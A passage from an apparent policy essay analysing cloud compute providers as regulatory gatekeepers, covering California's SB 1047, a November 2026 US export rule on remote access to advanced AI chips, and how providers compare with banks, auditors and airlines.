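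Operators would need written procedures for asking such customers who they were, how they were paying and what business purpose they had. They would also have to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat these checks before each further use on that scale. They would log the internet addresses and times of access, keep their records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. They would also need to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models. Unlike the federal identity checks, which were for foreign customers, these duties would cover Americans too.

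The bill would have required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing, but it didn't say when they had to do so. They wouldn't have had to report a suspicious customer or refuse one who planned to train a covered model, which would have been legal for developers who followed the rest of the bill.

The definition of a cluster also left a gap. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, the speed assumed earlier, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A customer could train a covered model in 100 days on a cluster of 29,000 chips, but the operator would have had no duties under the section because the cluster would be well below the threshold. Faster chips would have narrowed the gap, because a cluster would need fewer of them.

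As in the federal plan, operators were liable for a missing procedure even if no one was harmed. The attorney general could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations, and could also ask a court for damages. A $50,000 fine is about 0.04% of the rent on the $139 million run, so it would have mattered little to an operator that feared losing such a customer by asking awkward questions.

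One advantage of SB 1047's design over the federal plan was that an operator's duties depended on how much computing power a customer used. That amount appears on the customer's invoice, so an operator couldn't avoid the duties by not knowing the customer's plans. An operator could still gain by accepting whatever the customer said about those plans, since SB 1047 set no penalty for an honest assessment that turned out to be wrong.

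Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism also applies to the cluster section. The medical-imaging company with 5,000 chips would not have triggered any of the Californian duties, but the federal proposal would have required its provider to find out who owned it.

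## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

When Egan and Heim proposed their scheme in 2023, Chinese companies could rent advanced US chips that they weren't allowed to buy, and they still could in 2026. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export law didn't cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a company in Beijing.

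On 16 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had also written the 2024 proposal on cloud customers, announced a rule to close this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release.

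### What needs a licence

The main control applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, ships them between foreign countries, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides on applications case by case.

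The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later begins to supply such companies, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. For example, if an operator in Japan leases 2,000 chips to a local start-up and a Shanghai company buys the start-up a year later, the operator then needs a licence for a customer that raised no concerns when it signed. In Kraakman's terms, the operator is both a bouncer, which screens customers at the start, and a chaperone, which monitors them afterwards.

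Data centres that were already supplying these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments that were already on their way on 19 November can still arrive under certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline for these shipments as 21 December.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because it thinks they threaten national security less. The exemption is the only part of the control that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and an operator may find it hard to apply. Recommender systems run on the same hardware as language models and also need training, so the power and network readings that distinguish training from inference wouldn't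 show which kind of model the customer was training.

A separate control covers all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporters need a licence for these shipments, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent. In that case, the exporter only has to report the shipment.

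The examples below involve a data centre in Japan, which is not one of those five countries. BIS's limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022.

| What the data centre rents out | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| 500 H100s to a Beijing start-up | No |
| 500 H100s each to two unrelated Beijing start-ups | Probably, if BIS adds customers together |
| 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai | Yes |
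| 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company in which a Shanghai fund owns 30% | Probably not, but the operator should look into the fund's control |
| 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller that rents them all to a Beijing company | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop, only for recommending products | No |

### Converting the threshold into chips

Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), a measure BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Most AI chips can work at several precisions, and the one that gives the highest TPP counts.

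| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (fastest version) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks are enough to exceed the limit. The B300 gets its high score from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running trained models better than training them. At 8 bits it is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A customer who trains at that precision would get about a third less work from 201 B300s than from 758 H100s, although both groups of chips are just over the limit.

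With the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, 758 H100s would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, and renting them would cost about $13 million. A customer who stayed below the limit at one data centre would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 run. The limit is therefore far stricter than the thresholds in Biden's order and California's bill, and it would cover many companies far from the frontier.

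TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, whereas a FLOP threshold counts the work done over time. An operator knows the number and type of chips before it signs the lease, so it doesn't have to estimate utilisation or guess which jobs belong to one training run. But a customer can rent 700 H100s for as long as it likes without reaching the limit.

### Which customers and sites count together

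An operator has to add up the computing power it provides at a single data centre or across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies from each of three sites provides 6.3 million TPP per site, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 19 million and the operator needs a licence.

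Large cloud companies connect their sites in this way for ordinary reasons, such as having a backup if one building loses power. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators to find out whether BIS might treat their whole network as one, and to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese companies separate from the rest. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up to be among the main subjects of public comments.

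It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer of a data centre separately or to all of them together. BIS describes the control in one place as covering computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that all the Chinese customers count together. If so, an operator with 100 small Chinese customers renting eight H100s each would need a licence, although none of them could train a large model alone.

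A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at each one. If it could split the work between sites without losing much speed, its 7,000 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. BIS might argue that the customer's own connections made the data centres "linked", but each operator could reply that it didn't know about the others. This is compute structuring again, and the rule doesn't require operators to compare customer lists.

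### Knowledge and warning signs

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning in this rule as in the 2024 proposal, so a company can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. Under BIS's long-standing guidance for exporters, a company can normally accept what its customer says, but it must investigate any warning sign (a "red flag") before going ahead. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to ask about the final user.

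BIS occasionally adds to its list of red flags, and in December 2024 it added eight to help exporters spot risky transactions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. For a cluster lease, obvious red flags might be a three-week-old company ordering 2,000 chips, payments from an unrelated firm in Shenzhen, or a research team that claims to be Indonesian but always logs in from Beijing.

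BIS also states that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a shareholder in Shanghai with a 30% stake isn't a parent, but the stake is a reason to check who runs the company.

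The rule is less clear about an operator that makes no checks and sees no warning signs. BIS presents due diligence as part of complying with the control, but the licence requirement still depends on knowledge. If the customer is honest, the operator needs no licence and has apparently broken no rule, though the 2024 proposal would have penalised it for lacking a procedure. If the customer turns out to have a Chinese parent, BIS can argue that an operator that skipped checks it knew were mandatory was avoiding the facts. That argument would bring the rule close to a negligence standard.

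In the medical-imaging example, the customer's 5,000 chips would be more than six times the limit if they were H100s. If the cluster were abroad, the provider would only need to find out who owned the customer, which nobody at the provider knows. It wouldn't have to work out whether the model was dangerous or how many operations the training run used. The engineer's discovery looks like a red flag, and a manager who ignored it would be in a weak position.

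Ownership is easier to check than the purpose of a model, but the experiments with shell companies suggest it is also easy to hide. A Chinese developer could use a company in a third country with a local director and no visible parent. If the company's documents fooled a careful operator, the operator would lack knowledge of the true ownership, and the customer would get remote access to the chips.

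A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register also makes some Chinese chip buyers act as gatekeepers. One condition for a licence to sell them certain chips is that they rigorously screen their own customers to prevent remote access by prohibited parties. US inspectors would presumably find it hard to check whether buyers comply.

### Penalties and reach abroad

The Export Control Reform Act sets penalties much like those in the 2024 proposal. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes. BIS can also take away a company's right to trade in US-controlled goods.

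If H100s cost $30,000 each, 758 of them would cost about $23 million, and the maximum civil penalty for selling them without a licence would be about $45 million. The value of the transaction is harder to establish when a data centre changes customers, because nobody sells the chips. The two sides could argue over whether to count the price of the hardware or only the rent.

Civil liability under US export law is usually strict, and it is strict here for the five named countries. An exporter that sends chips to Malaysia without a required licence has committed a violation even if it thought it didn't need one. For remote access, BIS must also show knowledge. Any exporter can see the destination on the shipping label, but the data centre's customers are much harder to identify, so the different standards are sensible if the aim is to make companies careful without holding them responsible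 for things they couldn't have found out.

Many of the affected companies are foreign. The US claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and over most later transfers of them. Export law normally doesn't cover foreign products with only a small share of US parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exception doesn't apply to the new control. A chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

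Even with legal authority, BIS would struggle to collect a penalty from an operator in Jakarta that has no American assets and refuses to pay. A more practical threat is to cut off the operator's supply, either by putting it on the Entity List, which stops suppliers from sending it controlled goods without a licence, or by imposing a temporary export ban. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Losing access to new chips would hurt an operator that wants to buy each new generation much more than one that already has all the chips it needs and a five-year lease with a Chinese developer.

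Export law also forbids people to sell, finance, service or use an item if they know that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the rules in connection with it. A bank that lends against the chips or an engineer who repairs them might therefore be liable. This gives the government several gatekeepers for each data centre, and unlike the record companies in *Cox*, it doesn't have to prove that any of them intended to help with a violation.

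### Data centres that opened before the rule

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If some of those arrangements already needed a licence, the companies involved may face penalties for what they did before November 2026 and may also need permission to continue.

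The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the companies a strong reply. Wiley says that before this rule, export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access to places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. In its view, the rule considerably narrows the bureau's old position but does not abandon it entirely.

Guidance from earlier in 2026 also supports the companies to some extent. The department announced that it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had (NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*). That guidance concerned who received the chips, so it doesn't settle whether renting them out was lawful. Still, an operator could reasonably have concluded that its existing business was safe. Penalising that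 operator now couldn't undo past access, and would make other operators less willing to rely on official advice.

### Nvidia and its sellers

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule. In July 2026 it cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half and tightened its vetting, according to Constantin (2026), *Nvidia builds a white list*. Early in November it demanded that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the objection that this would "definitely hurt business".

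*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that when the rule came out, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. By the end of November, Nvidia was also reportedly requiring customer lists from neoclouds, the newer and usually smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Before it would allocate chips to a neocloud, the neocloud had to list its customers and how much capacity each customer needed. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement.

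If the report is right, Nvidia has become a gatekeeper for the neoclouds, which are gatekeepers themselves. It has considerable leverage over them because demand exceeds supply and its decisions determine which of them can grow. It may also see patterns that no single neocloud can. If ten lists each showed the same developer with 700 chips, Nvidia could spot the split, unless the developer had used a different shell company each time. But Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists, since they show which neoclouds have real demand and who their best customers are.

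Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further than the rule requires, telling neoclouds that they would supply nothing if *any* of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to two unnamed people cited by CNBC (reported in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a licence, exempts recommender systems and lets companies apply for a licence to do more. A neocloud could therefore legally rent a single server to a Shanghai hospital, but it couldn't then buy from these sellers.

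This is over-blocking, and it costs the sellers almost nothing as long as another neocloud will pay the same price for the chips. Unlike the 1986 immigration law, the rule has no ban on discrimination, so a neocloud that loses its supply for lawful business has no obvious remedy under it.

The rule has already affected neoclouds and their suppliers. In the week after it took effect, thousands of B300s went up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres began to look for American customers. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This shows that the rule is changing behaviour, but the total includes both deals that the government wanted to stop and deals that companies dropped out of caution, and some of the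 delayed deals may go ahead once BIS grants a licence.

SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and use data centres abroad to run finished models. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At an assumed two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips, roughly a thousand times the number of H100s that triggers the new control. If the estimate is roughly right, refusing to rent Chinese developers chips abroad will make their training slower and more expensive but won't stop it. China has threatened countermeasures, so either government could penalise operators with business in China for obeying the other.

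### Chips inside the United States

The rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it does little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that an American provider keeps in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would address this gap more directly by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as well as the movement of hardware. It would also strengthen the legal basis for requiring existing data centres to get a licence for a service that the department once considered outside export law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but there is no sign that the Senate has.

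Microsoft wants a broader duty to check customers. On 8 December 2026, its president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to make cloud providers identify the customers who use AI on their machines, one of five steps listed in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella (2026)). Smith had told the Senate in September 2023 that AI developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content" (Smith (2023)).

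The 2026 version is closer to the banks' system. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* describes a Microsoft white paper proposing risk-based checks on anyone seeking access to frontier-scale computing power or high-risk model capabilities. The checks would cover intermediaries and continue after the customer gains access. Providers would also have to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

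Smith argues that these checks would be especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't withdraw a published model from a dangerous user. But a user who needs a large cluster to run or retrain the model has to rent one, so the cloud provider may be the last company able to refuse. The checks would work only for uses that need a lot of chips.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the proposal too. *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* (Endicott, 2026) accuses the company of double standards and of making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. A company that already runs customer checks can meet a new legal duty more cheaply than one that has to build a compliance department. Microsoft suggests that large providers share their tools with small ones, and most small providers don't sell frontier-scale clusters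 anyway. But the neoclouds do, and they compete with Microsoft for the same large customers.

KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill. But the same administration issued the remote-access rule, which it justified as a way to keep computing power from China. Customer checks may therefore have a better chance in Congress as an export control than as part of an AI safety law. However, export-control checks would screen for Chinese ownership and could miss a dangerous customer from anywhere else.

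## How compute providers compare with earlier gatekeepers

Microsoft's proposal and the export rule both treat a company that rents out chips as something like a bank. The table applies Kraakman's four conditions to check that comparison and to see whether one of the other gatekeepers is a closer match. Each condition is phrased as a question, so that "yes" favours making the gatekeeper liable. Compute providers have three rows because the answers depend so much on the customer.

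| Gatekeeper | Do penalties on the wrongdoer fall short? | Does the gatekeeper lack its own reasons to refuse? | Can it stop the misconduct by refusing? | Can it detect the misconduct at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Sometimes, if the company has collapsed by then | Partly, since fees can outweigh reputation | Often | Often, unless the client forges its records |
| Banks | Often | Mostly | Partly, since criminals can change banks or methods | Rarely |
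| Airlines | Often, since the traveller is abroad | Yes | Yes, since other airlines face the same fines | Yes, except for good forgeries |
| Employers | Often, since there are too many workers to find | Yes, if they want cheap labour | Rarely | Partly |
| Internet access providers | Often, since there are too many infringers to sue | Yes | Rarely | Only after a notice, which identifies a connection and not a person |
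| Compute providers, with a frontier developer | Seldom | Yes | In doubt | The amount of computing, but not its purpose |
| Compute providers, with a little-known company leasing thousands of chips | Often | Partly | Mostly | The amount, and usually the customer's name |
| Compute providers, with someone renting a few machines | Often | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |

Two of the older entries are debatable. A company can look for another auditor, but only four big firms are left, so a large company that loses one has few alternatives and will have to explain the loss to investors. The entry for banks depends on whether we measure the money governments seize or the price launderers charge. The compute entries need more argument.

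### When a fine would be enough

A leading AI developer is much easier to fine than most of the people earlier gatekeepers deal with. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has a known address and a lot to lose. Suppose such a company could gain $500 million by skipping a required safety test and had a one in four chance of being caught. A fine of just over $2 billion would deter it, and it could pay that amount.

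A gatekeeper then adds little unless the gain is enormous. If a prohibited training run would give the developer a lead over its rivals worth $200 billion, the fine would have to exceed $800 billion, which few companies could pay. A fine also comes after the violation, so if the harm would be irreversible, it's better to have a gatekeeper who can stop the run on day 20.

Shell companies and anonymous customers abroad still meet Kraakman's first condition easily.

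### Where a refused customer could go

A compute provider can act faster than nearly any earlier gatekeeper. Curl and Rozenshtein compare cutting off cloud access to freezing a bank account, and contrast it with chip export controls, which may take months to cause shortages at a blacklisted company. They also note that the largest cloud companies are based in the US, whereas the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. US law can therefore reach most of the big providers.

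Speed helps only if the customer can't start again somewhere else. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon Web Services had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, then SpaceX with 3% and the neocloud CoreWeave with 2%. The top three had 61%, one percentage point less than a year earlier. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) put their share at two-thirds. But all these figures include ordinary storage and web hosting, so they're only a rough guide to who could supply a large AI cluster.

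Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of this computing power isn't for rent. Epoch AI notes that Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

Even so, the remaining 29% is a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 10% to 15%. That implies a total of 12 to 17 million, of which the five biggest owners' competitors would have 3.4 to 5 million. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier took 29,000 chips, less than 1% of the competitors' supply. Most of that supply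 was presumably in use, so a customer couldn't have rented 29,000 chips at a day's notice. But refusal by the five biggest owners wouldn't reliably stop a customer who needed such a small share of the rest. To stop that customer, nearly every provider with a large cluster would have to refuse, just as nearly every airline has to refuse a passenger to keep them from flying.

A US statute could bind Amazon and CoreWeave alike, so the main gap in coverage is abroad. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Those 60 or so sites, some of them unfinished, account for only about 27% of the world's AI computing power, so a customer can find a big cluster without using one of them. Alibaba has 4% of the general cloud market, and Huawei, Tencent and Baidu each have about 1%. A Chinese developer would turn to these companies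 first. A developer from elsewhere might be reluctant to put a valuable model on their machines, but might prefer that to having no machines.

Curl and Rozenshtein expect this problem to grow if cloud controls succeed. Effective controls give developers a reason to move to less regulated providers and other governments a reason to pay for their own clouds. Airlines don't face anything similar, because a traveller who wants to enter the US can't choose a destination with looser rules.

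### Developers that own their chips

Some frontier developers do not rent their compute from an outside provider. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, belong to companies with huge numbers of chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are middle estimates with wide margins (DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million).

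On the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 48% of the computing power that the five developers used, so outside providers could have cut off about half of it. For most of the rest, only the developer's own parent company could have refused to supply it.

The outside providers' half may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own more hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic also leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom. A leasing company can eventually take its equipment back, but it can't switch the equipment off if it doesn't run the data centre.

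Contracts can also delay a refusal. SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic under contracts that either company can end on 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). On the 29,000-chip cluster, a customer could complete 90% of a 10^26 run within the notice period. A gatekeeping law would have to let providers suspend service immediately, whatever the contract says.

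### After the model is trained

Refusing to rent someone a cluster achieves much less once they have a finished model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of thirteen H100s. A user could rent two eight-chip servers for $32 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Tech Policy Press uses the term "handover blindness" for the habit of watching training runs on public clusters and ignoring the private machines on which people later use the models.

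Providers keep some leverage over large commercial services. Serving a billion users takes a very large number of chips, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run its products and about half for research, including training. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, its providers could enforce the order. They could do little to stop a dozen people from running a copy of the model only for themselves.

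### Landlords with shares in the tenant

US rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but large cloud companies are among the biggest investors in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined three of these relationships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively.

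The developers had to spend a large part of this money on the investor's cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". The deals also gave the cloud companies rights to some of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusivity and a say in their decisions. The staff warned that contract terms and technical obstacles could make it harder for the developers to change providers. The staff didn't assess whether any of this was illegal.

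More recent deals are much larger than those. Zinner reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on. Broadcom will lend Anthropic $42 billion, through notes at 9% interest, to pay for its chips (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

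Much more money is due to flow the other way. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that over the coming years Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the provider seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A provider that cut Anthropic off by mistake might therefore release it from its remaining payments. A bank doesn't risk losing that much money when it closes a suspicious account.

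Refusal costs a provider even more if it owns shares in the developer. Suppose it owns 12% of a developer worth $500 billion, a $60 billion stake. The developer wants to train a prohibited model, and stopping the training run would cut the developer's value by a tenth. By refusing, the provider would lose $6 billion on its shares, on top of the $139 million in rent. The maximum civil penalty under the 2024 federal proposal would have been about $278 million for a lease of that size, so even a provider certain to be caught would have lost less money by hosting the run and paying the penalty.

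The 12% in this example is the cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Google's cap is 14.99%, and each investor can waive its own. Neither gets much formal control for its money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that carries almost no votes.

One could reply that a part-owner also loses if the developer causes a disaster. The provider in the example would lose its whole $60 billion if a scandal destroyed the developer, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of that is above about 10%. But the developer's other shareholders face the same choice in proportion to their stakes. A gatekeeper is meant to refuse when the wrongdoer wouldn't have stopped anyway, but a provider that thinks like a shareholder will usually agree with the developer.

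### Landlords that compete with the tenant

A provider can depend financially on a customer without owning any of it. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic's payments alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. By comparison, the large audit client described earlier supplied only 1% of its auditor's revenue.

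Compute providers and their customers depend on each other. On a podcast in November 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that SpaceX would likewise earn less if computing power became plentiful and cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the exchange. If Palihapitiya is right, SpaceX has plenty of leverage over Anthropic but would rather use it to raise prices.

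SpaceX also makes Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude. The FTC points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models too, and CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) adds that large cloud companies are an important sales channel for other developers' models. A provider that competes with its customers could be too strict as well as too lenient. It might use a vague safety rule as an excuse to delay a competitor's training run. An auditor has no such motive, since it doesn't sell what its client sells.

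Rivalry hasn't stopped the largest deals. SpaceX may receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic even though Musk has publicly criticised Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Smaller competitors have less to offer, and The Information reported in April 2026 that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting scarce chips to their own teams and bigger customers, leaving even well-funded start-ups struggling to get any.

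Providers are therefore likely to be lenient with a partner and strict with a small competitor, which is the opposite of what is needed if the partner has the more dangerous model.

Independent inspectors, like the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, could correct for some of this, but the provider would then serve less as a gatekeeper and more as a site where the inspectors do their checks.

### Customers who are cheap to lose

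A malicious customer renting 16 chips pays about $70,000 a quarter. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 650,000 times as much. Amazon has no financial reason to keep such a customer, and because chips are scarce, someone else will rent them. The difficulty is detecting the customer. Blocking legitimate customers by mistake would do the most harm to the start-ups that already wait longest for chips.

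The medical-imaging company is in between. Its 5,000 chips bring in about $88 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so somebody at the provider negotiated the lease and an engineer looks after the cluster. But the provider can replace the company. If finding another tenant takes two weeks, refusing costs about $3.4 million in lost rent. A penalty of twice a year's rent would be $175 million, so the provider should refuse if it thinks the chance of paying it is above about 2%. The airline in the earlier example had a similar threshold.

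This result depends on the market for chips. If the cluster would sit idle for six months, refusing costs $44 million, and the provider should take the customer unless the chance of the penalty exceeds 25%. Providers will therefore be stricter in a shortage than in a glut, even if the customers are equally dangerous. A regulator who judged the system by how it worked during the shortage of 2026 could easily be too optimistic.

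### What a provider sees that banks and auditors don't

An auditor can demand contracts, question staff and read the material it is checking, but usually months after the event. A bank sees payments as they happen but little of the activity behind them. A compute provider hosts the activity itself. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that it already measures chip-hours and energy use for billing, so regulators could use its records at little extra cost. A provider can measure how much a customer is doing better than a bank can, but it normally can't read the customer's code or data, so it is worse than an auditor at finding out what the customer is doing.

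Closer inspection would be more sensitive than it is in banking because providers and developers are rivals. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose training techniques that companies treat as trade secrets. FTC staff also worried that a cloud company could use what it learned through the partnerships to build a competing product. Some partnerships let cloud companies see a developer's intellectual property and performance data, or let the two companies place engineers in each other's offices.

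Under these arrangements, a provider that invests in a developer may also know far more about it than one that only rents it compute. The provider best placed to discover that a frontier developer is breaking the rules is therefore often the one that would lose most by acting on it.

### Large leases, frontier developers and small renters

Providers make the best gatekeepers when a customer needs a large cluster for months and has no other way to get one. Such customers include a company hiding its owners behind a shell and an unlicensed developer training a very large model. The provider has few of these customers, so it can spend days checking each one, whereas a bank may have minutes. The provider can also stop the run before the harm occurs, and can usually find another customer for the cluster. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise consider cloud controls particularly valuable when an immediate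 response matters, or when governments need to know who is developing AI. For this kind of misconduct, compute providers seem to be better gatekeepers than banks and nearly as good as airlines, as long as the main foreign providers face similar rules.

Sceptics can object that this leaves out the people most worth worrying about. The developers with the most capable models either own their chips or rent them from companies that depend on those developers. Criminals who want to use a finished model, or break into a hospital's computers, need so few machines that no provider is likely to notice them. The objection is right about both groups. If a frontier developer skips a required safety test, a regulator should pursue the developer directly and use the provider's records as evidence. Against hackers, a compute provider, much like an internet access provider, can act on a complaint but can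 seldom detect an attack in advance.

Political abuse is a separate danger, and it grows with providers' leverage. Curl and Rozenshtein fear that officials with broad power to cut off computing could target companies the governing party dislikes, or threaten a cutoff to get something unrelated to safety. Critics made the same complaint about Operation Choke Point, which worked through banks. A frontier developer has lawyers and could quickly find out why its service had stopped, but a start-up might be told only that its provider had no chips available.

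Providers will also be able to stop a narrower range of misconduct as training requires fewer chips. If the number required halves every year, as assumed earlier, the 29,000-chip run would need about 900 chips after five years, which a provider would still notice, and 28 after ten.

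## Which liability rule would suit compute providers

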